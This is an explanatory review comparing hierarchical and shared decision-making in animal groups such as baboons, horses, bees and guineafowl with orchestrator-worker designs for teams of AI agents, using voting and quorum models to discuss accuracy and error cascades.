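# Hierarchical and distributed control in groups of AI agents, and how errors spread: evidence from animal groups and agent teams

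## Who decides in a group: the terms and the questions

In a group under hierarchical control, one member makes the plan or the choice and the others carry it out, while under distributed control the members decide together. Biologists have long studied this difference in animals that travel, feed and nest together. Software developers now have to choose between the two when they build teams of AI agents, which are language models that use tools to work through a task step by step.

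When a troop of baboons has finished resting, one animal gets up and walks off in the direction it prefers, and the others can follow or stay put. According to *Coordination during group departures and progressions in the tolerant multi-level society*, a study of wild Guinea baboons, the rest of the group usually comes along once a critical portion has followed. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, describes how a group of agents can move a large program from one software framework to another. A coordinating agent gives each part of the program to a different agent, which updates the code and repairs the tests for that part. The coordinator then collects the results and tests the whole program. The baboons all end up doing the same thing, while the agents do different tasks assigned by the coordinator.

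### Shared and unshared decisions

In a shared decision, many members of a group contribute; in an unshared decision, a single member or a small minority decides and the rest follow. Most real cases lie between the two. Conradt and Roper (2005), in *Consensus decision making in animals*, describe a continuum. At one end, a particular animal decides for everybody, and at the other, all members count equally. In the middle, some subset, such as the adult males, counts for more than the rest. Conradt and Roper use "unshared" only for decisions made by a single animal. Smith, Gavrilets and colleagues (2016), in *Leadership in Mammalian Societies*, extend it to decisions made by "one or a very few" members. The wider sense is more useful because strict dictators are uncommon.

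In wild chacma baboons, the dominant male picks the feeding patch even when his choice goes against the interests of most of the troop (Conradt, Roper and List, 2010, *Consensus Decisions*). In red deer, a majority of the herd determines when it leaves a resting site. A honeybee swarm falls between these cases, since a few hundred scouts choose the new nest for everyone.

Conradt and colleagues treat all of these as aggregation rules, meaning functions that turn the members' individual choices into one outcome for the group. One can picture each member having a weight, with the group adopting the option that has the most weight behind it. Equal weights produce majority voting, and putting all the weight on one member produces dictatorship. Many groups instead use a quorum, which is the number of members that must back an option before the group acts on it. A quorum can be a majority, or it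 can be smaller or larger. Animals can use one without counting, for example by judging roughly whether more of the herd is standing than sitting.

A decision's place on this continuum does not determine who benefits from it. Conradt and Roper point out that a dominant animal that decides alone on poor information can harm itself, and that an equally shared decision rarely benefits all members to the same extent.

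### Dominance, leadership and control of the outcome

Dominance, leadership and control have to be measured separately, though people often confuse them. Dominance is priority in contests over food or mates. Leadership, in its everyday sense, is going first and having others follow. Control is the power to determine what the group does.

Going first is weak evidence of control. Smith and colleagues note that an animal may set off early out of impatience or need, for example because it is the hungriest. An animal can also have control without going first. In *Inferring influence and leadership in moving animal groups*, Strandburg-Peshkin, Papageorgiou and colleagues recount an older observation of a troop of olive baboons in which others proposed departures, but the troop left only if one particular old female followed. *Multidimensional social influence drives leadership and composition-dependent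 success in octopus–fish hunting groups* similarly distinguishes animals that influence a group by starting a movement from animals that hold it back by staying still.

Control can also differ between aspects of the same decision. Meerkats near the front of a group had more influence over its direction but showed no sign of having more influence over its speed, according to *Disentangling influence over group speed and direction reveals multiple patterns of influence*. The question of who leads may therefore have no single answer, even for one group at one time.

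Horses are the clearest test of whether the usual definitions of leadership agree, because the idea of a lead animal is so well established for them. Traditionally, the leader is said to be the stallion or an old mare. In *Is Leadership a Reliable Concept in Animals?*, Bourjade, Thierry and colleagues (2015) followed two families of Przewalski horses, one of twelve animals and one of six, in a 380-hectare enclosure in France. They recorded 42 movements in the larger family and 43 in the smaller, all between feeding sites or to shelter. None took place in the breeding season, when stallions herd their mares. They then applied three common definitions of a leader to the same animals.

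| Definition of the leader | Family of twelve | Family of six |
|---|---|---|
| Sets off first | A 15-year-old mare (11 of 28 departures) and a 5-year-old mare (8 of 28) | No horse more often than chance |
| Walks in front halfway through the journey | The 5-year-old mare (5 of 11 journeys) | An 8-year-old mare (11 of 21 journeys) |
| Draws the others after it fastest | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |

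The three definitions give different leaders, and in some cells no leader. Rank does not support the traditional picture either. In the larger family, the stallion ranked second, but he set off first only twice and never walked in front on the journeys where observers could score a single front horse. In the smaller family, the stallion ranked highest but headed one of 21 journeys, and the mare that headed most of them ranked lowest of the four adults.

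Bourjade and colleagues think the horses decided before the first one departed. In the twenty minutes before a departure, about three horses on average made preparatory moves, such as walking to the edge of the group and pausing there. A horse that did this departed first only about a fifth of the time. Two or three horses also left simultaneously in a third of the larger family's movements and a fifth of the smaller's. The researchers conclude that several horses shared each decision. That is plausible, but they infer it from who took part in the preparations and did not show that each participant changed the result. The samples are also small (five journeys out of eleven, for example), and finding no differences in how fast horses attracted followers is weak evidence that none exist. The disagreement between the definitions is a more solid finding, since it requires only measuring the same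 horses in three ways.

### AI agents, orchestrators and workers

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop, using tools and responding to what they return. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) define this loop formally in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The agent starts with a description of its task. At each step, the model reads the history so far and picks an action, such as searching the web or running code. The system then adds the action and its result, called an observation, to the history. If the history becomes too long for the model to read, the system cuts it short, so a long-running agent can lose track of its earlier work.

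An orchestrator is an AI agent that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. Developers also call it a lead agent or a planner. A worker is an agent that carries out a part the orchestrator assigns. An orchestrator can decide on the parts after looking at each new task instead of following a fixed list, as the central model does in Anthropic's short programming guide *Orchestrator workers* (2024).

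An agent can be called the orchestrator without controlling the team's decisions. Kim and colleagues list several things that a team's designers must settle, including how the orchestrator combines the workers' answers, whether it can override them, and when the work stops. The decision is shared if the orchestrator counts the workers' votes and reports the majority answer, and unshared if it reads their answers and then substitutes its own.

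### Four topologies

A team's topology is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. Kim and colleagues compare four topologies, which a code review can illustrate. Suppose a programmer proposes a change to a program, and four agents check it: one for security holes, one for missing tests, one for style, and one for fit with the program's overall design.

In an *independent* topology, the four agents never communicate with one another. Each sends its report to an aggregator, a component that merges the outputs. In the version Kim and colleagues tested, the aggregator only joins the reports and does not compare them, so contradictory reports remain in the combined output.

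In a *centralized* topology, every message passes between the orchestrator and a worker. Suppose the security agent finds a login flaw that should affect the design agent's conclusions. The security agent cannot tell the design agent directly, so the orchestrator has to recognize that the finding is relevant and pass it on. Anthropic warns that critical details often disappear after several such handoffs.

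A *decentralized* topology has no orchestrator, and any agent can message any other. The security agent tells the design agent about the flaw, the style agent reads the exchange too, and the four discuss the change over several rounds until they agree on a verdict. Anthropic describes a related arrangement in which agents read from and write to a shared store of findings instead of messaging each other directly.

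A *hybrid* topology keeps the orchestrator and adds some direct links between workers. For example, the security and design agents might message each other directly, while the other two report only to the orchestrator.

The number of links grows much faster in a decentralized team than in a centralized one. A centralized team with *n* workers needs *n* links, one from the orchestrator to each worker. In a decentralized team of *n* agents, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs can talk. When *n* is 4, the teams have 4 and 6 links, a difference that hardly matters; when *n* is 100, they have 100 and 4,950. More links let useful information travel directly, but they also give each agent more to read and let mistakes spread by more routes. Kim and colleagues found that which of the four structures worked best depended on the task.

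A topology only limits who can hear whom. It is easy to confuse with decision-sharing, because a centralized network looks like a hierarchy. But a fully connected group may defer to its most confident member on every question, and its decisions would then be unshared even though its topology is decentralized.

### Consensus and division of labor

The baboons and the coding team also have different kinds of problem to solve. The baboons face a consensus problem, in which the options exclude one another and the group splits unless everyone settles on the same one. For Conradt and colleagues, consensus requires only that all members comply with the outcome, whether or not they like it. The coding team faces a problem of division of labor. Each member does a different part, and the parts must fit together afterwards.

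Most animal studies of group decisions concern consensus, often about when to leave or where to go, while most orchestration concerns division of labor. AWS's *Workflow for orchestration*, a guide for Amazon cloud users, recommends an orchestrator for tasks whose parts call for agents with distinct knowledge or tools. Findings about one kind of problem do not necessarily apply to the other. For example, a majority of deer picking a good moment to leave is no reason to think a majority of agents would divide up a program well.

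However, a group can divide labor without an orchestrator. Conradt and Roper distinguish consensus decisions from combined decisions, in which animals choose individually but their choices together affect the whole group. Their examples include ants, bees and other highly social insects, which often take up foraging or nest cleaning according to local need, without any member assigning the tasks.

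Each kind of problem can also contain the other. Agents that divide up a program still face a consensus problem, because they have to agree on how the parts will exchange data. If nobody settles this, two agents can each do sound work that fails when combined. Anthropic gives the simpler example of two agents that edit the same file in incompatible ways.

### Three questions to ask of any group

*How accurate are its decisions?* Accuracy means how often the group picks the better option in a consensus problem, and whether the combined product works in division of labor. Pooling many opinions helps when members make different mistakes, because the mistakes tend to cancel. It helps much less with correlated errors, which members tend to make together. Five agents that run on the same language model may all misread an instruction in the same way, and the misreading will then win a vote among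 them. Accuracy also requires a right answer that everyone wants. Bees choosing a nest have one, since the best site is best for the whole swarm. In many hoofed animals, females with young prefer safer but poorer feeding grounds than males do, so the group's choice determines which members are worse off.

*What happens when a member errs or fails?* In an error cascade, one member's mistake spreads to others who copy it or build on it. *Quorum decision making facilitates information transfer in fish shoals* explains that indiscriminate copying can cause this in animals, with many individuals repeating the unhelpful behavior of one or a few and gaining nothing. The route by which influence spreads also matters. Strandburg-Peshkin and colleagues contrast an animal that influences two others directly with one that influences the second only through the first. The group ends up in the same place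 either way, but in the second case removing the middle animal breaks the chain. Designers of agent teams can break the chain deliberately with a checkpoint, where work must pass a test before others may rely on it.

Anthropic notes that if an orchestrator fails, the whole group stops, whereas agents that work from a shared store carry on when one of them drops out. But two agents using a shared store can keep responding to each other's findings indefinitely without getting closer to an answer.

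*Who can take control?* Capture occurs when a member, a minority or an outsider controls a group's decisions for ends the rest do not share. An unshared decision is not in itself capture. A group may let a leader act without consulting it each time because that is quicker, which Smith and colleagues call delegated leadership. They rated leadership in eight mammal species and eight small-scale human societies, and judged that in most of them leaders gained no more than their followers or only modestly more. These are expert ratings of a small sample, but they count against the assumption that whoever decides also exploits the rest. Shared decisions can also be captured. Someone who wants to control an unshared decision has to win over or replace whoever makes it, but in a group that acts on a quorum, they need only supply enough members to meet it. With a quorum of five in a group of a hundred,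 five members can commit the other ninety-five.

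## When a group decides better than its leader: the models

Suppose a group must choose between two options, one of which is better for every member. The leader picks the better option 85% of the time, and each other member picks it 70% of the time. The group can follow the leader or take a vote. A large enough vote can pick the better option more often than the leader does, depending mostly on whether the voters make their mistakes independently or together.

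### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out the basic case in 1785. The modern version of his theorem, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half (competence), and that knowing one voter is right gives no information about whether another is (independence). If both assumptions hold, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches 100%.

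For an odd number of voters *n*, the probability that the majority is right is

*P*(*n*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *k* = *n*.

Each term is the probability that exactly *k* voters are right, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose those *k* voters. If five voters are each right 70% of the time, the chances that exactly three, four or five of them are right are 30.9%, 36.0% and 16.8% respectively. The majority is therefore right about 84% of the time, slightly less often than the leader. With seven voters, the majority is right about 87% of the time, more often than the leader, and with twenty-one it is right 97% of the time.

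This comparison is slightly unfair to the group, because a leader usually has a vote too. If the leader and two ordinary members vote as equals, the majority is right 84.7% of the time, slightly less often than the leader alone. With four ordinary members, it is right 87.7% of the time. The difference comes from the odds of being right, which are 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1, for the leader and 2.3 to 1 for an ordinary member. Multiplying the odds of two independent members who agree gives 5.4 to 1, slightly below the leader's odds. So the group should back this leader against two dissenters, but not against three if nobody else sides with the leader.

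If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, the theorem's result reverses, and adding voters makes the majority less accurate. When each voter is right only 30% of the time, a majority vote is right 16% of the time with five voters and 13% with seven. A group therefore does better to ask fewer members about a question that misleads most of them.

### Shared information and the best size for a group

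A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but their errors are still correlated if they have seen the same misleading evidence, learned the same way of thinking or worked in the same noisy room. The same is true of AI agents that share one language model. In the extreme case, extra members add nothing. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, a simulation study, includes groups of up to 100 agents that all consult the same cues in the same order, and every such group decides exactly as a single member would.

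Partial sharing is more common, and it is enough to change whether the leader or the vote is more accurate. Suppose that half the time every voter copies one shared signal, which is right 70% of the time, and that the other half they judge independently. Each voter is still right 70% of the time, but the group's accuracy is now the average of 70% and *P*(*n*), which is 77% for five voters and 79% for seven. Since *P*(*n*) cannot exceed 100%, no group can get past 85%, so the leader now does better than a vote of any size.

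Adding voters still makes the group more accurate in this example, but only up to a ceiling. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved more generally that, under more defensible assumptions than Condorcet's, large groups are more accurate than small ones but still fallible.

*Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (Kao and Couzin, 2014) changes the set-up slightly and reaches a different conclusion. In its model, each member chooses a cue separately, instead of all members switching to the shared signal together. A member uses a private cue with probability *p* (which here is not a voter's accuracy) and otherwise uses a cue that everybody perceives in the same way, such as a landmark. The private cue is right with probability *r*L and the shared cue with probability *r*H, and the majority decides.

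If *p* is one half and both cues are right 70% of the time, then in a very large group half the members follow the shared cue, 35% follow a private cue that is right and 15% follow a private cue that is wrong. This means 85% of the votes are right when the shared cue is right, but only 35% are right when it is wrong. The majority therefore always matches the shared cue, even though only half the members use it, and the group is right 70% of the time, no more often than one animal alone.

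| Number of voters | All judge independently | All copy one signal on half of occasions | Each uses the shared cue half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 74% | 74% |
| 5 | 84% | 77% | 75% |
| 7 | 87% | 79% | 75% |
| 21 | 97% | 84% | 72% |
| Limit for huge groups | 100% | 85% | 70% |

In the last column, accuracy peaks at five voters because chance matters more in a small group. When the shared cue misleads, five voters sometimes include three with correct private information, and the group decides correctly 24% of the time. Chance can also lead five voters to the wrong decision when the shared cue is right, but this happens less than 3% of the time. Chance has almost no effect on a huge group's decision, so the group is wrong whenever the shared cue misleads.

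The two results are compatible. Dietrich and Spiekermann's kind of theorem requires voters to have what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a tendency to competence. Roughly, for every occasion on which voters' chance of being right is somewhat below one half, there must be at least one on which it is equally far above. The set-up in the last column doesn't meet this condition. Voters are right 35% of the time on the 30% of occasions when the shared cue misleads, but there are no occasions on which they are right 65% of the time. When the cue misleads, a large group is almost certain to be wrong, even though each voter is only somewhat more likely to be wrong than right.

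The advantage of small groups disappears if members rely enough on private information. Kao and Couzin show that accuracy climbs towards 100% as groups grow if *p*, the probability that a member relies on a private cue, is greater than 1/(2r_L), where r_L is the probability that the cue is right. Above that threshold, more than half the group is expected to follow correct private information. If private cues are right 70% of the time, *p* must exceed about 71%.

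How often animals would pass that tipping point depends on how they choose cues. Kao and Couzin calculated that large groups do best for half of all combinations of cue reliabilities if animals always use the more reliable cue, for 18% if they use each cue in proportion to its reliability, and for none if they choose at random. These percentages assume that every combination is equally common, so they do not estimate how often large groups do best in nature. The tipping point does not depend on this assumption.

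A large group can also behave like a smaller one if it decides in two stages. Kao and Couzin (2019), in *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy*, modelled groups in which subgroups vote first and the group then adopts the choice of most subgroups. This discards the minority view within each subgroup. Nine independent voters who are each right 70% of the time reach 90% accuracy in a direct vote but 88% as three subgroups of three, about the same as seven voters in a direct vote. Losing information this way reduces accuracy when cues are independent, but it can improve accuracy when animals share misleading cues, for the same reason that small groups do well.

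### When to follow an expert

In the worked example, the group knows who its best judge is and how accurate that judge is. Katsikopoulos and King (2010), in *Swarm Intelligence in Animal Groups*, compared voting with following an expert, the most accurate member, in simulated groups of three to fifteen animals. They drew each member's accuracy at random around an average of 10%, 50% or 90%.

For a single decision, the expert did better than the vote when members' average accuracy was 10% or 50%, especially in larger groups. When it was 90%, the two did equally well. If members are on average no better than a coin toss, combining their votes helps little, but a larger group is more likely to contain one animal that is much better than the rest. The expert's advantage comes from variation between members, which the worked example leaves out by making all the ordinary members equal.

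Katsikopoulos and King cite a mathematical result that voting is best when accuracies are "flat" and following the expert is best when they are "skewed". If everyone is right more often than not, the expert should decide alone when the expert's odds of being right are greater than everybody else's odds multiplied together. With the odds from the worked example, a leader at 5.7 to 1 should decide alone in a group with two ordinary members, whose combined odds are 5.4 to 1, but not in a group with four, whose combined odds are nearly 30 to 1.

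A group that cannot tell which member is the expert does better by voting than by following one member. Suppose one member of a group of three is right 85% of the time and the other two are right 70% of the time. Following the expert beats a vote by 0.3 percentage points, so the group must identify the expert more than 98% of the time to do better than voting. In a group of five with one member at 85% and four at 70%, a randomly chosen leader is right 73% of the time, and a vote is right nearly 88% of the time.

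Katsikopoulos and King examined this problem and report that the expert still came out ahead, but their test is weaker evidence than it sounds. In one version, each of the other animals copied an informed leader with a fixed probability and otherwise chose the opposite. When the probability of copying was 10%, the vote was right 27% of the time and the leader 75%. But these followers had no information of their own, and most voted against an animal that was usually right, so the vote was bound to do badly. The score for the expert rule was the true expert's accuracy, so it does not show what happens to a group that follows the wrong animal.

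Katsikopoulos and King reach a different conclusion for repeated decisions. In a third model, the group keeps a record of past successes and failures, and follows the expert only while the expert's record is far enough ahead of the others'. Within about twenty decisions, the simulated groups settled into voting more often than following, unless the first decision was very likely to be right. Katsikopoulos and King conclude that stable groups should usually pool their information, while animals that rarely decide together should follow whoever knows most. However, this model tracks which rule a group would use given its estimates of accuracy, not how often each rule gives the right answer, so it is only indirect evidence that voting is more accurate in the long run. The advice for temporary groups is also hard to apply, because animals that have just met have had the least opportunity to learn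 who the expert is.

### The cost of a decision when members want different things

In all of these models, one option is best for everybody. But when animals have to stop feeding at the same time, the best time to stop often differs between them, because some are hungrier than others. Conradt and Roper modelled this in a 2003 paper in *Nature*. Each member has its own ideal stopping time, and the harm to it is proportional to the gap between that time and the group's. A despot stops the group at its own ideal time. Under majority rule, the group stops when more than half its members want to.

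Suppose five animals would ideally stop grazing after 20, 30, 40, 60 and 100 minutes. If the group stops once a majority wants to, it stops at 40 minutes, and the animals miss their ideal times by 20, 10, 0, 20 and 60 minutes, or 110 in total. If the animal that prefers 100 minutes decides, the total is 250. If the animal that prefers 20 minutes decides, it is 150. No other stopping time has a lower total than 40 minutes, because any change from 40 moves the group further from the ideal times of at least three animals and closer to those of at most two.

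Group members lose less under shared decisions mainly because those decisions are less extreme. The majority's stopping time is always in the middle of the range, whereas a despot's preference can fall anywhere in it. A despot that happened to prefer 40 minutes would leave this group no worse off than a vote would.

Majority rule benefits some animals more than others. If each animal sometimes wants to stop early and sometimes late, all except the despot do better over time under majority rule. If the same animals always want to stop early, they do better under a despot that shares their preference, though more than half the group still gains from voting. The best size of majority also depends on which mistake is worse. If stopping too early does twice as much harm as stopping too late, the group should wait until two-thirds of its members want to stop.

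Conradt and Roper then let the animals misjudge their own ideal times. If these errors are small compared with the differences between members, majority rule remains cheaper even when the potential leader is better informed. If the errors are large, an experienced leader can be worth following, provided that

σ(leader) < 1.25 σ(others) / √*n*,

where σ is the typical size of an animal's error and *n* is the size of the group. The right-hand side shrinks as the group grows because independent errors partly cancel when a group acts on its middle estimate. In a group of five, the leader's typical error must be below 56% of everyone else's. In a group of 25 it must be below a quarter, and in a group of 100 below an eighth.

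The advantage of group decisions here depends mainly on members knowing their own needs reasonably well. If they do not, and the group is small, an experienced despot can leave everybody better off. The formula also assumes that members' errors are independent. If they all misjudged the weather in the same way, for example, their middle estimate would be no better than one animal's, and a better-informed leader would be worth following in a group of any size.

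### A bee colony with and without a planner

Voting and stopping times are consensus problems, whereas *Daring few, patient many* (Kim, Kilpatrick and Josić, 2026, *PNAS*) models division of labor among foraging bees. At each step, every bee either stays in the hive or spends a fixed amount of energy to forage. Conditions switch at random between good and bad. Foraging gains energy on average in good conditions and loses it in bad ones. The bees can't observe the conditions directly, but they all see how many foragers return with food, so they all share the same estimate of how likely conditions are to be good.

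In the centralized version, a planner uses that belief to choose how many bees to send out. The planner sometimes sends a few bees even when they will probably lose energy, because the colony needs to find out when conditions improve. The researchers calculated the policy with the highest long-run average return. In the leaderless version, each bee has its own threshold and forages whenever the colony's belief that conditions are good rises above it.

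Kim, Kilpatrick and Josić prove that the leaderless colony can match the planner exactly if the bees' thresholds are taken from the planner's policy. For example, if the planner would send one bee once the belief reaches 20%, a second at 30% and all the rest at 50%, then one bee gets a threshold of 20%, another 30% and the others 50%. The same number of bees then go out in both colonies at every level of belief. The proof shows that bees following fixed rules can do as well as a planner, even though no bee knows the others' thresholds or has the colony's total return as a goal. Because the thresholds were chosen to match the planner's policy, it does not show that an arbitrary leaderless group would do as well.

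In the model, most bees in a large colony share one threshold, the belief at which foraging breaks even, and a few bolder bees explore below it. The best number of explorers grows only with the logarithm of the colony's size, because each additional explorer loses the colony as much as the last but mostly rediscovers what the others have found.

The result reverses if the thresholds lack the right spread. If every bee forages only when it expects a profit, no bee is exploring when conditions recover, and the colony can go hungry in good times. In the extreme case, every bee needs to be more than 50% sure that conditions are good before it forages. After a run of failures, all of them stay home. Without new information, the colony's belief drifts back towards 50% but never exceeds it, so no bee goes out again. With too many bold bees, the colony detects every improvement but wastes energy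 in bad times.

The claims about resilience have much weaker support. In *Can leaderless societies get stuff done?*, a University of Colorado Boulder news article about the research, Kilpatrick says of the two versions that "those models behave identically", which follows from the mathematics. He also says that a group with one decision-maker is very vulnerable if that individual dies or loses contact, whereas a leaderless group has other lines of communication. That is plausible, but the paper reports no simulation that removes the planner to compare the results. Kim, Kilpatrick and Josić's preprint described centrally governed groups as "inherently vulnerable" to the planner's loss. The published paper omits that phrase but still describes leaderless groups as more robust to noise and disturbance, citing earlier work.

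The researchers tested the leaderless colony with imperfect communication. It still divided into a few explorers and a cautious majority, but it needed somewhat more explorers to perform comparably. They also showed that a suitable spread of thresholds can develop in a population that starts out uniform, either through selection on the colony's returns or as bees with poor results change their thresholds. These findings make the leaderless colony more believable, but they do not show that it is more resilient than a planned one.

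Engineers have found a similar equivalence for groups of sensors. In *Collective intelligence as a public good*, Leonard and Levin (2022) describe methods that let robots estimate a changing signal as accurately as a central unit that receives every measurement, even though each robot exchanges measurements with only a few neighbors. The guarantee holds only if a chain of links connects every pair of robots and they exchange updates often enough. Leonard and Levin note that a central unit can fail or introduce delays, but also that air-traffic control needs one. For both the bees and the robots, the leaderless version works partly because communication is good.

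### How a social network can produce a leader

A group may end up following one member even if nobody chose that arrangement for its accuracy. *From Social Network (Centralized vs. Decentralized) to Collective Decision-Making* (Sueur, Deneubourg and Petit, 2012) describes a simulation of ten animals at rest, any of which could set off first. The others became more likely to join as more of their close associates started moving. Every animal had the same total affiliation to divide among the others, and no animal was dominant, better informed or more inclined to start.

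The networks ranged from a star, in which nine animals had ties only to the tenth, at the center, to an equal network, in which every animal had the same ties to all the others. The researchers ran 10,000 simulations for each network. When the central animal in the star set off first, an average of 9.99 of the ten animals ended up moving, and the first follower left after about 7 seconds. When one of the other nine set off first, only about five ended up moving, and the first follower left after more than two minutes. In the equal network, it made no difference which animal started.

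The star therefore produces something close to an unshared decision, even if the central member makes no threats and knows no more than the others. The group's accuracy also depends on who is at the center. The group is right 85% of the time if that is the leader from the worked example, and 70% if it is an ordinary member. Sueur and colleagues suggest that central leadership is faster and shared decisions are more accurate, but their simulations covered only speed and how many animals follow, not accuracy.

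The pattern depends on the outer animals having no ties to one another. In the next most centralized network, they gave three-quarters of their affiliation to the central animal and the rest to one another. Those ties were enough for almost nine animals to move when an outer animal set off. Sueur and colleagues conclude that decisions switch abruptly from unshared to shared once the outer members interact, although the central animal still attracted its first follower much sooner than an outer animal did.

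They compared the simulations with five captive groups of macaques, lemurs and capuchins, having also used data from these groups to set how strongly the simulated animals copied one another. As in the model, central and other animals differed more in how many followers they attracted when the group was more centralized. However, this difference was about a hundred times larger in the real groups, and the model did not predict how quickly the first follower joined. With only five groups, the comparison supports the direction of the effect but provides little evidence of its size, and influences that the model omits, such as rank and experience, could also have contributed.

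## Baboons and guineafowl: ranked groups that share their decisions

Baboons and vulturine guineafowl live in groups with a strict dominance hierarchy, and high-ranking animals push the others off good food. Researchers have tested whether these same animals also decide where the group goes, by tracking nearly every adult in a group and by putting out food that a few animals could keep for themselves.

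### How olive baboons choose whom to follow

For *Shared decision-making drives collective movement in wild baboons* (2015), Strandburg-Peshkin, Farine and colleagues fitted GPS collars to 25 olive baboons in Kenya, about four-fifths of the adults and subadults in one troop. The collars recorded each animal's position every second during daylight for 14 days.

The researchers used changes in the distance between two baboons to infer which one was trying to lead, which GPS tracks do not show directly. Suppose baboon A walks at least five meters farther away from baboon B. If B then follows and closes the gap, A has "pulled" B. If A comes back instead, B has "anchored" A.

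Several baboons often tried to pull the same animal at around the same time. The researchers scored these initiators' agreement from 0, if their directions cancel out, to 1, if they all head the same way. For two initiators, the score is cos(θ/2), where θ is the angle between their directions, which gives 0.71 at a right angle. Baboons generally followed more than half the time if the score was above 0.3. When initiators disagreed, baboons were less likely to follow the more initiators there were. Vice reported that one disagreement lasted over three hours.

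The angle between two initiators' directions also affected which way a follower went. If the angle was less than about 72 degrees, the follower took a path between them. Above about 96 degrees, it chose one direction or the other. A simple model of group movement had predicted this switch, which is plausible because a middle path keeps a follower close to both initiators only when their directions are similar. When the initiators formed two clusters, followers tended to choose the larger one, and did so about 80% of the time if it had at least three more members.

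Baboons did not preferentially follow dominant animals. Damien Farine, one of the researchers, summarized this result in a University of Oxford press release as "one baboon, one vote", which overstates the evidence because baboons can ignore rank and still give some companions more weight than others. *Both Nearest Neighbours and Long-term Affiliates Predict Individual Locations During Collective Movement*, another GPS study of a wild troop, found that four to six neighbors best predicted a baboon's movements, and that its preferred companions best predicted its location more than ten minutes later.

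### When baboons follow a dominant male to food

King, Douglas and colleagues (2008), in *Dominance and affiliation mediate despotism in a social primate*, found nearly the opposite in chacma baboons in Namibia. King's doctoral thesis, *Leadership, coordinated behaviour, and information use in a social primate* (2008), describes the experiment in detail. The team put out maize at a fixed site in the home range of each of two groups, one with 22 adults and the other with 14. They provided about 80 grams per adult, but the patch was small enough for a minority to keep the rest away. Each group had 20 days with a compact patch and 20 with one twice as large.

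The whole group visited the maize on 60 of the 80 days, usually traveling straight from its sleeping site. Visits lasted 83 minutes on average, more than 30% of the time the baboons normally spent foraging in a day. The dominant male was usually the first to arrive and, in most conditions, ate the most. Most of the others ate less than they would have in the same time on natural food.

The male may have arrived first simply because an animal that can claim the best food has reason to hurry. King also classed visits to the maize as despotic in advance, reasoning that only a minority could gain from them. The 20 days when the whole group did not visit are more informative. The smaller group stayed away on 12 of them, and on nine of those the dominant male was guarding a fertile female. He was never guarding one on a day when the group went. This suggests that the group's destination depended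 on his priorities. However, King describes only one guarded female, so the nine days are probably not independent tests.

Followers could refuse to go to the maize, but they usually went. The larger group stayed away on two days and split on six. When it split, about four baboons went to the maize, which is roughly how many stood to gain from it, and the others foraged elsewhere.

King saw no herding or other coercion. Baboons that groomed more with the dominant male tended to arrive sooner after him, while genetic relatedness made no detectable difference. King suggests that friendship with the male brings long-term benefits, such as protection for infants, that outweigh a poor morning's feeding, but the experiment did not measure those benefits. Half the adult females in the smaller group had grooming ties with the male, compared with a third in the larger group, where all the splits happened.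 This difference fits King's explanation, but it comes from only two groups.

### Why the two baboon results are compatible

The two teams studied different kinds of decision. The olive baboons were making many small choices while foraging naturally, and a dominant animal would often have had no special stake in the outcome. The chacma baboons were choosing whether to visit a known place where one animal could expect a large meal. Baboons are also more aggressive at such patches. *Social effects on foraging behavior and success depend on local environmental conditions* reports a median of 0.03 aggressive encounters per minute on natural food and 1.37 at experimental patches.

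The two studies also used different species, olive and chacma baboons, but the food patch is a more likely explanation for the contrast. King and colleagues later watched ordinary departures among chacma baboons in Namibia and found that rank, age and sex did not predict who would be followed, although the alpha male tended to be somewhat more successful than average at getting others to follow, EarthSky reported.

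The same rules for following could produce both results. If the dominant male sets off for the maize and his grooming partners go with him, most of the moving baboons are soon heading that way, and an animal that follows the majority will go too. Nobody has shown that this happened in King's groups. A good test would track the whole troop while offering food that only some animals can reach. The Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior's *How do troops of baboons make decisions?* describes similar experiments. Baboons quickly learn which patches they can feed at, so the researchers know in advance which animals will want to go where.

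### How excluded guineafowl lead the group away

King's baboons were traveling towards food, while *Shared decision-making allows subordinates to lead when dominants monopolize resources* (Papageorgiou and Farine, 2020) examines how groups of vulturine guineafowl leave it. These large birds live mostly on the ground in stable groups. In 2,113 contests among members of three groups in Kenya, the researchers found a steep hierarchy in which males always outranked females. They then put out seeds at dawn in a circle 1.5 meters across, with nine grams for each bird, and recorded 41 visits by seven groups.

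All the birds fed when they arrived. After an average of 4.7 minutes, dominant birds began to drive subordinates off the seeds. Some subordinates tried to get back in, but more and more ended up at the edge of the patch, where they pecked about 0.06 times a second, compared with about four times a second on the patch. When about 13 birds had gathered at the edge, one walked away and the others there began to follow.

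The dominant birds then abandoned the seeds and went after them. The last bird left about 8.2 minutes after the group had arrived. Birds that stayed to the end were still pecking 2.7 times a second in the final ten seconds, so the food had not run out. In one group where every bird wore a GPS tag, the last to leave was unusually far from the others and moving unusually fast, as you would expect of a bird catching up. This counts against the idea that dominant birds were steering from the back.

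An excluded bird started 35 of the 41 departures, or 85%. In a group of 22 adults, the size of one of the study groups, 13 excluded birds would start about 59% of departures if every adult were equally likely to go first. On the same assumption, the top three males would have started at least four of the 33 departures for which the researchers could check, but they started none.

Papageorgiou and Farine compare the 13 birds to a quorum because the number did not depend on group size. The evidence for a threshold is weak. The number varied widely (standard deviation of five), and if birds keep gathering at the edge, there will be some average number there when one leaves, whether or not that number affects the departure. A sharp rise in the chance of a successful departure at around 13 birds would be stronger evidence. The only failed attempt does fit a quorum, since the first bird driven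 off tried to lead while all the others were still feeding, and none followed.

Hunger is a simpler explanation for who led. Birds that cannot reach the seeds lose almost nothing by leaving, unlike birds feeding on the patch. When one of the groups fed on scattered natural food that no bird could monopolize, higher-ranking birds were more successful at starting its movements, based on 183 observed departures. Subordinates therefore seem to have gained influence when dominants shut them out of the patch, though this compares natural food with an artificial patch.

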